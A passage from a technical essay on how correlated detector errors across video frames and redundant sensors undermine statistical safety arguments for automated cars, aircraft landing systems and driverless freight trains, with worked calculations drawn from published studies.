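The beta-binomial model gives an even higher figure. With a miss rate of 6.7% and a correlation of 0.05, the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is about 2%, compared with 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ if the misses are independent. The effect is stronger than for the airport sign, where the same correlation raised the failure rate 43-fold. In 55 independent frames, the number of misses is rarely far from its average of 3.7, so 14 is very unlikely, but differences between cars don't average out over more frames. However, most of the 2% comes from cars that the detector misses in perhaps a quarter to a third of frames. The tracker would bridge many of those misses, so this figure exaggerates the danger much more than the calculation with undetectable cars does.

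### Crashes per hour

To convert these results to hourly rates, *The missing link* assumes that the car drives at 40 kilometers an hour, passes an intersection every 500 meters, and finds a stopped vehicle at each one. The car therefore makes 80 approaches an hour, so the hourly crash rate is 80 times the chance of a crash per approach.

| Assumption | Chance of a crash per approach | Crashes per hour | Average time between crashes |
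|---|---|---|---|
| Measured miss rate of 5.2%, independent misses | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 21,000 hours |
| Published bound | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.008 | 125 hours |
| Published bound, one car in a thousand always missed | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.09 | 11 hours |

The paper gives the bound as 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which also comes to 0.008 crashes an hour at 36,000 frames an hour. All the hourly rates are too high for real traffic, because a car that keeps meeting stopped vehicles cannot average 40 kilometers an hour, and many intersections are clear.

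No manufacturer could defend a car that might hit a stopped vehicle once every 125 hours. But Salay and colleagues wanted to demonstrate a method and did not claim that this detector is safe. Their total also excludes other kinds of crash.

The difference between the table's first and last rows is more worrying. A developer who wanted to improve the published bound would naturally test more frames. This would narrow the confidence intervals and, if the measured miss rate stayed the same, bring the bound close to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, or one crash in 21,000 hours. But if the detector never finds one car in a thousand, the true rate would be at least one crash in about 12 hours, more than 1,600 times as high. Testing more frames makes the estimate of the average miss rate more precise, but the formula still spreads the misses evenly over all cars.

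### Separate formulas for unusual cars

Salay and colleagues recognized that independence fails for unusual cars, so they proposed a separate linking expression for those cars as future work. The calculation with one car in a thousand is the simplest version of that proposal. It keeps the binomial formula for typical cars and sets the chance of a crash to 1 for unusual ones.

The paper's safety case could accommodate this with little change to its structure. It already divides encounters by conditions that affect perception, such as crowding, and allows a different formula for each. The paper suggests estimating how common such conditions are from outside sources, such as sales statistics for vehicle colors and shapes. If engineers discovered that the detector fails on a certain model of trailer, they could look up how many are on the road and add a term for it.

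This doesn't help with cars that nobody has identified as difficult. The template's term for omitted risks covers only crash scenarios missing from the hazard analysis. The analysis includes the scenario of a stopped car ahead, so an undetectable stopped car would not count toward that term. It would fall among the "ordinary" scenes, where the formula treats its misses as independent. Salay and colleagues do note that any remaining special cases should be separated from the ordinary category.

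### The 2025 monitoring study

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* reuses the stopped-car case with a different detector, the camera-based YOLOv5, and adds a monitor that predicts when the detector is unreliable. The data are 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes.

The monitor is a fuzzy classifier, so an image can belong partly to a group. It groups images by weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur, and learns a rule for each group that predicts whether the detector will make an error. It found ten groups and classified two as unreliable. One consists of very dark images of city streets at night. The team excluded both groups from the conditions in which the car may drive itself.

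This approach could reduce correlated errors caused by darkness or a blurred lens, which can last for a whole encounter. It does little about errors caused by unusual vehicles, because the monitor's inputs describe the scene and the image quality but not the vehicle ahead. On a clear day, the monitor would not distinguish a strangely shaped trailer from an ordinary car.

The study's safety calculation doesn't address the independence problem either. It keeps the count of 14 misses but omits the step from single frames to 14 misses in 55. Instead, it multiplies a miss rate of 23% by the original case's 0.0022 stopped cars per frame to get 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to about 18 crashes an hour.

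The team describes the assumption that every miss leads to a crash as conservative. But using the single-frame miss rate for a whole approach is correct only if the detector misses a car in every frame or in none. If misses were independent at a rate of 23%, the chance of missing the car in at least 14 of 55 frames would be about 40%. Under the original case's counting rule, the single-frame rate can therefore understate the risk.

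The 23% is also hard to reconcile with the study's own test of the monitor. Only about 0.5% of the test images, roughly a dozen, contained a hazardous miss of a car ahead. The monitor caught none of these misses and raised unnecessary alarms in about 3% of images. A neural network that the team tested for comparison caught most of them but raised unnecessary alarms in 77% of images, which would make the automated car almost unusable.

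The team attributes its monitor's lack of benefit to having excluded unreliable conditions beforehand, which left little to improve. The result is weak evidence about monitors of this kind because it rests on only a dozen misses. Still, all of those misses occurred in conditions that the monitor had helped classify as reliable. The study tested separate images, so it also can't show whether any of the misses would have lasted for 14 frames.

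## How much a test on correlated frames proves

The crash calculation in *The missing link* uses a miss rate of 5.2%, measured on 1,479 frames. If those frames are independent, the upper limit of the 99% confidence interval is 6.7%. If they instead show 74 cars in 20 frames each, and misses of the same car have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of frames gives about 141 independent frames, and the upper limit rises to about 10%. The number of frames per car and the correlation are assumptions, since the paper doesn't report them. Raising the limit from 6.7% to 10% increases the calculated chance of 14 misses in 55 frames from 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ to about 8 × 10⁻⁴, even if the binomial formula is otherwise correct.

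More frames of the same cars would hardly help. With 100 frames of each car, the test's 7,400 frames would provide only as much evidence as 147 independent ones. One frame from each of 1,479 different cars would provide 1,479 independent frames.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they survey several patients from each doctor's practice. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* warns that ignoring the grouping makes confidence intervals too narrow. If patients within a practice are very similar, the effective sample size approaches the number of practices. Even a weak correlation matters in large groups. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* shows that when each group has 1,000 members, a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard error 3.31 times as large as it would be without correlation. A camera that takes 30 images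 a second collects 1,000 frames of one parked car in 33 seconds.

*Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) measures the effect on video. The models in this study try to pick the true continuation of a clip from 11 candidates, in 27,000 trials drawn from 704 videos. For the most accurate model, the 95% interval is ±0.53 percentage points if the trials are independent and ±1.12 points if the calculation keeps all trials from a video together. The 27,000 trials are therefore worth about 6,000. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* gives a formula for working back from such a comparison to the correlation:

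ρ = (D − 1) / (k − 1)

Here D is the factor by which grouping increases the variance, and k is the average number of observations per group. With about 38 trials per video, ρ is only about 0.09. For another model on the same trials, the interval widens by a tenth, and ρ is below 0.01. The correlation ρ depends on the model as well as the videos, so engineers can't reuse one detector's value for another.

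The loss can be much greater in driving data. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied a rule that discards a lidar detector's uncertain detections. They tested whether a rule chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, still keeps the share of false detections below a limit in another, such as rain. Of 240 tests, 168 were conclusive when they counted each frame as independent, but only 5 were when they counted each recording as independent instead.

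Counting recordings instead of frames is a conservative correction. A 20-second nuScenes recording has about 40 labeled frames, and their average varies less than a single frame does, but the statistical test does not account for this. The effective number of independent samples is probably between the number of recordings and the number of frames. Patel and Jung are still right to count recordings, because the stated error probability does not hold for dependent frames.

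### What each estimate needs

Engineers should estimate the per-frame miss rate from a few frames of each of many objects. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* makes the same point about household surveys, where smaller clusters can partly compensate for a smaller total sample. The frames must also cover distances and conditions in the same proportions as real operation.

Estimating the correlation requires more frames of each object. Suppose a detector misses 10% of sign images and ρ is 0.05, which is already too high for Pai's vote to meet its target. Two images of each of 1,000 signs would produce an average of 14.5 double misses, compared with 10 if the images were independent. Chance could easily produce that difference. With 12 images of each of 100 signs, the variance in the number of misses per sign would be 55% higher than under independence, which the test would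 usually detect. The second plan needs 1,200 images instead of 2,000, but it would estimate the miss rate less precisely.

Even a precise value of ρ does not determine how often a vote fails. Estimating the probability of a hazardous error run per encounter requires complete encounters, with every frame in its original order and labels that identify each object across frames. The vote or tracker that processes them must be the same one the vehicle will use. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of encounters, not the number of frames in each.

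### Fifteen thousand encounters without a failure

Pai's target is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per encounter. If the true failure probability is q, the chance of n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. To support the target with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when q equals the target:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0002) ≈ 15,000

Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if none of n patients has a side effect, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. This "rule of three" also gives 15,000 here.

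A good system could easily fail such a test. With independent images and a 10% miss rate, Pai's vote would be four times better than the target, but it would still have a 53% chance of at least one failure in 15,000 encounters. Allowing some failures makes the test fairer but longer:

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a system four times better than the target passes |
|---|---|---|
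| 0 | 15,000 | 47% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 67% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 79% |
| 3 | 38,800 | 87% |

The engineers must choose the row before the test begins. If they extend the test each time it fails, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

Detecting a bad system takes far fewer encounters. A detector that misses every frame of one sign in ten would probably fail within the first 10 encounters. With a 10% miss rate and a beta-binomial correlation of 0.05, the vote misses 2.2 × 10⁻³ of signs, so the first failure would come after about 450 encounters on average. A test of a few hundred encounters is therefore worthwhile even if 15,000 are not feasible.

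Pai's own sample size, 26,393 independent images, comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The tolerance ε is 0.012, half the gap between the required miss rate of 10% and the 12.4% at which the vote would just meet the target. The permitted chance δ that the measured rate is off by more than ε is 0.001. Pai notes that the inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution. A normal approximation would give about 6,800 images.

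These images would establish the average miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points. They would not show how the misses cluster, so the detector that always misses one sign in ten could pass. The 15,000 encounters would answer the safety question directly but would not establish the per-image miss rate. At 12 images each, they contain 180,000 images, which is more than the image count in Pai's method, even though that count is larger than 15,000.

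The images also have to be independent. If a team takes 12 images of each sign and ρ is 0.05, it needs about 41,000 images, from about 3,400 signs, to match the precision of 26,393 independent images.

At half a sign per flight hour, ordinary operation would take 30,000 hours to produce 15,000 encounters. A team can collect them faster by seeking out signs and measuring separately how often aircraft meet them. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) uses this approach for obstacles on the road. One data set gives an upper limit on the failure probability per obstacle, and another gives an upper limit on the number of obstacles per kilometer. If each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, their product holds with at least 95%. Requiring 97.5% confidence instead of 95% raises the number of failure-free encounters needed from 15,000 to about 18,400, but the team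 avoids most of the 30,000 flight hours.

### Dependent encounters

Ten approaches to each of 1,500 signs count as fewer than 15,000 independent encounters. If the detector misses certain signs on every approach, repeat visits add no information about how common such signs are. The 95% upper limit on their share is then 3/1,500, or 0.2%, which is ten times the target.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculate how dependence weakens a failure-free test. They use a Markov chain in which each test fails with probability x, and a failure follows another failure with probability λ:

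P(no failure in n tests) = (1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose x is 2 × 10⁻⁴ and λ is 90%, perhaps because the aircraft makes many taxi runs in the same fog. Failures then come in groups of ten on average, and the test needs about 150,000 encounters. If λ is 100%, all encounters succeed or fail together, so any number of them proves no more than one.

Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who thinks independence is likely but gives positive correlation a 5% chance. As successful tests accumulate, the assessor's most cautious confidence in the system first rises and then falls toward zero. A long perfect record becomes stronger evidence of a flawed test than of a reliable system. For example, the test cases may all be easy, or the software that checks the results may miss failures.

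This result comes from a worst case in which every test has the same outcome. That case seems implausible for signs at many airports on different days, but much less so for a simulator that draws every sign with fresh paint. The companion paper by Salako and Zhao (2022), *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, finds that a few failures can eventually support more confidence than none, because a mix of passes and failures rules out perfect correlation. Consecutive failures require more testing afterward than isolated ones.

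### Keeping related frames together

Dividing frames at random between development and testing puts near-copies of the same image in both sets. Patel and Jung point out that ISO/PAS 8800, the document on AI in vehicles, lists this as a lack of independence. In their 112 tests on nuScenes with frames divided at random, no chosen rule clearly exceeded its limit in the condition they had chosen it for. When they divided whole recordings instead, the chosen rule did so in 5 of 113 tests. The difference is small, but in the direction one would expect if random division hides failures.

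The bootstrap is a common way to calculate a confidence interval without a formula for the correlation. It creates many artificial test sets by drawing from the real one with replacement, recalculates the result for each, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. When samples within a group are correlated, it has to draw whole groups to preserve that correlation. *Prediction or Persistence?* draws 704 videos from the original 704, 10,000 times, and includes every trial from a video each time that video is drawn. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) resamples the 150 nuScenes validation scenes rather than their 6,019 labeled frames.

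The right group to resample may be larger than a scene, because several scenes can come from one drive, with the same weather and camera. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) therefore also resamples complete driving logs, and lists four measured changes that are indistinguishable from zero at that level. A practical way to choose the group is to try larger ones until the interval stops growing. In *Prediction or Persistence?*, the interval grows from ±0.53 points for single trials to ±0.78 for continuous runs and ±1.12 for videos, but only to ±1.19 when all videos of the same person are kept together.

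For one long recording, the bootstrap can draw blocks of consecutive frames, which must be long compared with the time over which errors stay correlated. *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026), a study of methods for reconstructing moving scenes, measures how long image quality stays correlated. The integrated autocorrelation time is about 6 frames in one video and 47 in another, so the study uses blocks of 15 and 50 frames. The 50-frame blocks are barely longer than the autocorrelation time, so the resulting interval is probably still somewhat too narrow. For Daedalean's landing system, where the autocorrelation time is about three seconds, blocks of 10 seconds or more would be reasonable.

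Subsampling recalculates the result on many smaller samples, drawn without replacement, and adjusts the spread of those results to the full sample size. *Measuring Reliability of Object Detection Algorithms for Automated Driving Perception Tasks* (Xu, Blanchet and colleagues, 2021) used it on 3,768 KITTI images to estimate the chance of a collision, given a car's speed and the distance at which a detector places the nearest object. To get narrower intervals, the paper assumed that the distances of different objects in one image are independent, given the image, which made the sample about four times as large.

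Xu and colleagues' intervals are valid only if the objects are independent. Patel and Jung used almost the same number of KITTI validation images and report that theirs come from just 45 drives. Xu and colleagues sampled individual objects, which scatters the frames of a drive over many samples and hides their correlation. They left video for future work and expected the independence assumption to be harder to apply there. Subsampling can handle video if each sample is an unbroken stretch of a recording.

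The method compares true and detected distances, so it also includes only objects that the detector found. A car that the detector never finds does not affect the estimated collision risk. The intervals therefore describe only errors in distance, and a safety argument would need a separate test for missed objects.

### Missed samples and missed events

In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) apply several of these methods to robots that work near people. They placed simulated stationary robots in real videos of pedestrians and ran a detector and tracker on the images. A robot should stop whenever a person comes within half a meter. Each combination of a person, a robot and a frame is one sample. An unsafe event is an unbroken series of samples in which the same person is too close to the same robot. The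 system misses the event if it never tells the robot to stop during that series.

In one scene, a system using the best method tested for locating people and a rule based on full distance missed 56.7% of unsafe samples and 45% of unsafe events (806 of 1,778). The average event lasted 2.8 samples, about a second. If every event had lasted that long and the misses had been independent, the system would have missed only about 20% of events. Some of the gap arises because events differ in length, and correlation probably explains much of the rest.

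Taiwo and Ekechi resample 10-second blocks instead of treating frames as independent, which gives an interval of 51.5% to 61.1% for the share of unsafe samples missed. Treating the 4,981 unsafe samples as independent would give about 55.3% to 58.1%. The samples therefore give only about as much precision as 400 independent ones would. Taiwo and Ekechi acknowledge that even the wider interval is approximate, because the test half of the video lasts about three minutes and contains only about 18 blocks.

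The 1,778 events are not independent, because they involve only 78 people and one undetected person can walk past several simulated robots. An engineer who put these events into the zero-failure formula would greatly overstate the evidence.

Counting missed samples and counting missed events can also rank systems differently. In a second scene, with a less accurate method of locating people, Taiwo and Ekechi compared a rule that considers only sideways distance with one that uses full distance plus a safety margin. The rule with the margin missed slightly more samples (78.4% versus 77.9%) but fewer events (1,696 versus 1,766 out of 2,470). Its misses were spread more evenly across events.

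They recommend reporting both counts, with intervals based on time blocks, and stating how many misses occur because the system has no position for the person. In the first scene, such misses accounted for 33.0 of the 56.7 percentage points. Their definition of a missed event would be too lenient for a moving vehicle, because a stop command in the last sample counts as a success even if it comes too late. A better count of missed events would include every event without a stop command early enough to prevent a collision.

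### Injecting error runs in simulation

Recorded encounters will rarely contain enough long error runs to show what a vehicle does during them. In a simulator, engineers can hide an obstacle from the driving software for any length of time and see whether the car crashes. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* used similar car-following simulations. Such experiments can show how long a run must be to cause harm, but not how often such runs occur. Fixed counts such as 14 misses only approximate the harmful length.

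Simulation can estimate that frequency only if it includes a model of the errors. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) combine such a model with importance sampling, which simulates rare errors more often than they occur and then corrects the estimate for this. They report accurate failure probabilities for an automatic braking system from a practical number of simulations.

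A Markov chain illustrates the principle. If each miss has a 50% chance of being followed by another, about one error run in 8,000 reaches 14 frames. If the simulator raises that chance to 90%, about a quarter of runs do. Weighting each of those runs by (0.5/0.9)¹³, or about 0.0005, recovers the original rate of one in 8,000.

A simulated estimate can be statistically precise and still wrong. If the true chance that another miss follows a miss is 60% instead of the modeled 50%, runs of 14 missed frames are about 11 times as common, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake. The model must also reproduce how errors relate to traffic, since fog can cause both a long error run and a dangerous situation. Importance sampling can make rare runs frequent only if the model allows them. A chain fitted to short gaps in detection assigns almost no probability to the detector never finding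 a car, so the share of such cars still has to come from recorded encounters.

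## Whether a second detector or sensor supplies independent evidence

If a detector misses a car in every frame, collecting more frames will not help. A second channel, such as another network, sensor or viewpoint used to detect the same objects, might find the car. How much the second channel helps depends on which causes of error the two share.

| Second channel | Causes of error it can break | Causes it shares with the first |
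|---|---|---|
| Another network on the same image | Flaws in one network's design or training | Blur, glare, occlusion, distance, gaps in common training data |
| Another camera close by, same network | Image noise, pixel alignment, dirt on one lens | Weather, light, the object's appearance, every weakness of the network |
| Another camera with a very different view | Occlusion, misleading arrangements of objects | Weather, light, weaknesses of the network |
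| Lidar beside a camera | Darkness, glare | Fog, heavy rain, snow, most occlusion, small or distant objects |
| Radar beside a camera | Darkness, much bad weather | Most occlusion, errors in common software, timing or calibration |

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by origin. Fog and rain degrade camera images and lidar scans. Radar works well in darkness and bad weather, but its signal can bounce off surfaces and produce phantom objects. Faulty synchronization can corrupt the combined data even when each sensor works perfectly. The team released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded data, including bursts that last for many frames. The paper demonstrates these faults on example recordings but does not measure how often detectors fail together.

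### Ten frames or two detectors

Suppose a detector always misses 2% of objects and misses the others in 5% of frames at random, as in the mixture model. A second detector has the same figures, and half of the objects it always misses also defeat the first. So 1% of objects defeat both detectors, 1% defeat only the first and 1% only the second. The vehicle accepts an object if either detector finds it in any frame. The chance of missing an object is then:

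- ten frames from one detector: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 2.0%
- one frame from each of two detectors: 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.05² ≈ 1.3%

Two frames from different detectors miss fewer objects than ten from the same one, but only because random misses are fairly rare. If they affected more than about 9% of frames, the ten frames would do better, because two attempts would miss too many of the easy objects. Five frames from each detector do better than either option, missing 1.0% of objects, nearly all of which both detectors consistently miss.

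The correlation between the two detectors' misses is only 0.13 in single frames, because random misses hide most of the overlap. Combining frames removes the random misses and leaves the persistent ones, which raises the correlation to 0.49. An engineer who assumed the detectors were independent would calculate a miss rate of 0.48% for one frame from each, about a third of the true rate, and 0.04% for five frames from each, which is too low by a factor of 25.

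A second detector can also help with error runs that end on their own. The detector that misses 360 of 36,000 frames an hour, in runs that average 14 frames, produces about ten runs of at least 14 misses an hour. If a second detector has the same error pattern but its runs start independently, both miss the object for 14 frames in a row about 0.07 times an hour. Most of this gain disappears if fog starts the runs in both detectors.

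As with a low K in a multi-frame vote, accepting an object when either detector reports it lets through more false detections.

### Several networks on one image

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) trained three networks of different designs on the same German traffic signs and tested them on about 6,300 images. AlexNet misclassified 5.8% of the images, VGG16 2.6% and EfficientNetB0 1.9%. A majority vote among the three was wrong on 2.1%, slightly more than EfficientNetB0 alone.

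If the three networks' errors were independent, at least two would be wrong on only 0.31% of images, or about 19. The vote was wrong on about 134. The networks must therefore have made errors on many of the same images, which is plausible because they were given identical pixels and trained on identical examples.

A better method of combining the networks helped a little. Gao and colleagues added up the probabilities that the networks gave each sign, with more weight for the safer networks, and the error fell to 1.6%, about 17 fewer mistakes than EfficientNetB0 made alone. The most dangerous confusions, such as reading a 30 limit as 80, fell from 17 to 11. The team also tried a weighted vote on the sign names, but EfficientNetB0 had 57% of the weight, so the other two networks could never outvote it.

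*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* compares extra networks with extra cameras in a driving simulator. For each image, it counts all real objects and false detections and calculates the share that every network or camera gets wrong. One detector with one camera gets 19.4% wrong. Five different networks all get 4.4% wrong together, while five cameras mounted 30 centimeters apart and running the same network all get 9.7% wrong together. Similar networks share more errors. YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, which are both from the YOLO family, share errors on 15.6%, while the less closely related FCOS and SSD share errors on 7.1%.

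These figures overstate the benefit of redundancy in two ways. A false detection by one network raises the total without adding a shared error, so a network with many false detections can lower the shared percentage. The calculation also counts a result as correct whenever any version is right, but a vehicle has no way to determine which version that is. When the networks voted in the main experiment, the best combination used four of them and reached a mean average precision of 0.609, compared with 0.588 for the best single network.

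### How much test data redundancy saves

Redundancy can reduce the testing needed as well as improve detection. If two channels fail independently and the vehicle fails only when both do, each channel's failure probability can be as high as the square root of the vehicle's target, which takes less testing to demonstrate.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) calculates how much two independent channels would reduce the test data needed for German roads. It starts from one fatal accident per 250 million kilometers and sets a stricter target for perception of one per five billion. Testing the whole system directly against that target would take at least 1.5 trillion labeled frames. With two independent channels, each would have to be shown to fail no more than once in about 70,000 kilometers, which reduces the total by a factor of 28,712,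 to 52 million frames.

To measure independence, Gottschalk and colleagues record a 1 for each test image that a network gets wrong and a 0 for each that it gets right. They then calculate the correlation between the two networks' records. If both channels have the same small failure probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between channels, not between frames. When p is one in 70,000, even a ρ of 0.01 makes the first term about 700 times as large as the second. The saving falls from 28,712-fold to about 100-fold, or about 40-fold if each channel needs its own test set.

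The correlations in their experiments were far higher. They trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and low-resolution photographs. Pairs trained on the same data had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74, and pairs trained on separate data had correlations of 0.57 to 0.66. Using a different architecture or different starting values made almost no difference. They rejected independence with a statistical test in every case, even when they compared only images of similar difficulty.

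The team also trained networks to avoid each other's errors. Strong pressure brought the correlation for letters below 0.3 but reduced the average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. Mild pressure, which brought the correlation to about 0.5, raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point from 93.5%.

Errors were less correlated when the networks had different viewpoints. Five networks each classified three-dimensional digits from a different angle, and their errors had an average correlation of about 0.25. All five were wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. The individual networks were wrong 18% to 30% of the time, which is far too often for use in a car.

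Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that correlations like these would reduce the required test data by a factor of ten at most. Their formula suggests a smaller reduction for two channels, about fourfold at a correlation of 0.25 with a shared test set. At a correlation of 0.6, testing each channel on its own data would take about 1.5 times as many frames as testing the complete system.

They also calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as the original test. So an engineer can't avoid the large test by first showing that the channels are independent, unless other evidence supports that claim. The experiments are weak evidence about the correlation in a good driving system, because the networks were small and made errors on roughly a tenth to a third of images. But they do show that engineers can't assume channels are independent just because they were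 trained and designed separately.

ISO 21448 accepts redundancy as a reason for less testing. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, an annex allows separate, easier targets for each channel if the channels have no failure modes in common. They describe two models of redundant sensors from Berk and colleagues, a binomial model for independent errors and a beta-binomial model for dependent ones. The beta-binomial model is more realistic, but using it requires measuring the correlation between the sensors' errors. Betschinske and colleagues add that a fully independent channel for a function as complex as emergency braking is typically neither affordable nor desirable.

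### Camera and lidar on the same objects

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the nuScenes validation recordings and checked which of them found each of 187,544 labeled objects. The published shares are enough to calculate how often both detectors would miss an object if their errors were independent.

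| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

Within 10 meters, the camera detector finds two thirds of the objects that the lidar detector misses. But at every distance, the two detectors share more misses than they would by chance, and the correlation is highest for distant objects. Both sensors collect little data on an object that is small and far away. For example, Cao and colleagues found that both detectors missed 82% of distant pedestrians with few lidar points.

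The miss rates are high partly because a detection counts only if its box, seen from above, overlaps the true box enough. If a camera detector finds a car but gets its distance wrong, the result can therefore count as a miss. This probably affects the camera more than the lidar, and it could hide some of the correlation between the two sensors' failures to detect an object at all.

The study does not separate results by weather or light, and it leaves radar to future work. A comparable object-by-object count for radar seems to be missing. The study also scores each labeled frame separately, so it can't show whether both detectors miss the same car for several seconds.

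*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defends redundancy without requiring complete independence, provided that two channels fail together at most c times as often as independent channels would. It acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidars, but argues that they cause different mistakes. The camera may miss an object, while the lidar may report a phantom because particles in the air reflect its light. These errors do not coincide if the safety argument treats misses and phantoms separately.

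That is a fair point about phantoms, but fog can also weaken the lidar signal and make it miss the same object as the camera. The measurements by Cao and colleagues, which concern only misses, give a c of 1.8 within 10 meters and 1.5 overall. Such values look harmless, but c cannot be large when both detectors miss so much. For two channels with the same miss rate p:

c = 1 + ρ(1 − p) / p

If the correlation stayed at 0.16 while both miss rates fell to 1%, c would be about 17. At miss rates of 0.01%, it would be about 1,600. Nobody knows whether the correlation would stay the same as detectors improve, but a small c measured on poor detectors is no reason to assume that c would be small for good ones.

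### Six channels on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) relies much more heavily on independence. It proposes a camera system for driverless freight trains traveling at up to 120 kilometers an hour. Each of the system's three modules has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes as soon as the three modules disagree. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it.

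They assume a miss rate of 4% per channel. If the two channels in a module are independent, it misses 0.04², or 0.16%, of obstacles. They also assume that an obstacle or badly degraded images occur twice in 24 hours. The failure rate is then:

(2 / 24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 300 times better than the paper's target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A single module would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour (the paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵), so the system meets the target only when the miss rates of independent modules are multiplied together.

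If all six channels miss the same one obstacle in a thousand, the failure rate rises to at least 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 830 times the target, even if each channel's average miss rate is still 4%. The target allows at most about one such obstacle in 830,000. In the beta-binomial model, a correlation of 0.05 between channels raises the failure rate to three times the target, and a correlation of 0.6, typical of the small networks in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, raises it to about 10,000 times the target.

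Gleirscher and colleagues recognize that the channels might not be independent and propose a test. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer. A χ² test, which compares observed combinations with those expected by chance, then checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent. If they aren't, the developers must retrain or redesign the network. Gleirscher and colleagues report no results from such a test.

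The proposal tests the wrong quantity. Two channels that work well should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test could reject a pair whose errors are independent. It could also accept a pair in which one channel uses edges and the other uses texture in different parts of the image, even though both could miss a dark obstacle at dusk. Testing whether the channels miss the same obstacles would be more relevant.

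Even that test would have limited power. If one obstacle in a thousand defeats both channels and their other misses are independent, the correlation is only about 0.024. A χ² test would need roughly 14,000 independent obstacle images for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation. To show directly that no more than one obstacle in 830,000 defeats all six channels, engineers would have to test about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss.

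Fog and snow are the main common causes that Gleirscher and colleagues consider. They expect the sensors to detect an image without visible shapes, or one full of noise, and to stop the train. This should work in dense fog. In light haze, nearby tracks and trees may still be clearly visible while a distant obstacle is not, so nothing in the image would obviously trigger a fault report.

Whether two channels appear independent in testing also depends on the mix of test images. Suppose each channel misses 2% of obstacles in daylight and 50% at dusk, independently within each condition. On daylight images, both miss 0.04% of obstacles, which is the product of their miss rates. If a tenth of real obstacles appear at dusk, both miss about 2.5% overall, more than five times the 0.46% predicted by multiplying their average miss rates. A test database drawn mostly from daylight would understate how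 often both channels miss the same obstacle.

The proposed test draws its images independently from a database, whereas the sensors on a moving train record the same obstacle in many successive frames. This difference alone does not make the calculation too optimistic, because the chance of missing an obstacle throughout the approach can't exceed the joint miss rate in the last frame from which the train can still stop. But to measure that rate, the test images must show obstacles at the train's stopping distance, which is long for a freight train, and in the conditions the train will meet.

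Errors that are independent between channels can still be correlated between frames. To improve the result further by multiplying over ten frames, engineers would need evidence that the shared misses end during the approach. The usual reason to combine frames here would be to reduce false alarms, which the hazard calculation leaves out. With ten frames a second and one false alarm per million frames in each of six channels, the train would brake unnecessarily about once every five hours. Requiring several detections before braking would prevent many of these stops if the false alarms were brief.

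A useful test would therefore run all six channels together on complete approaches and count the obstacles that the system reports too late for the train to stop.
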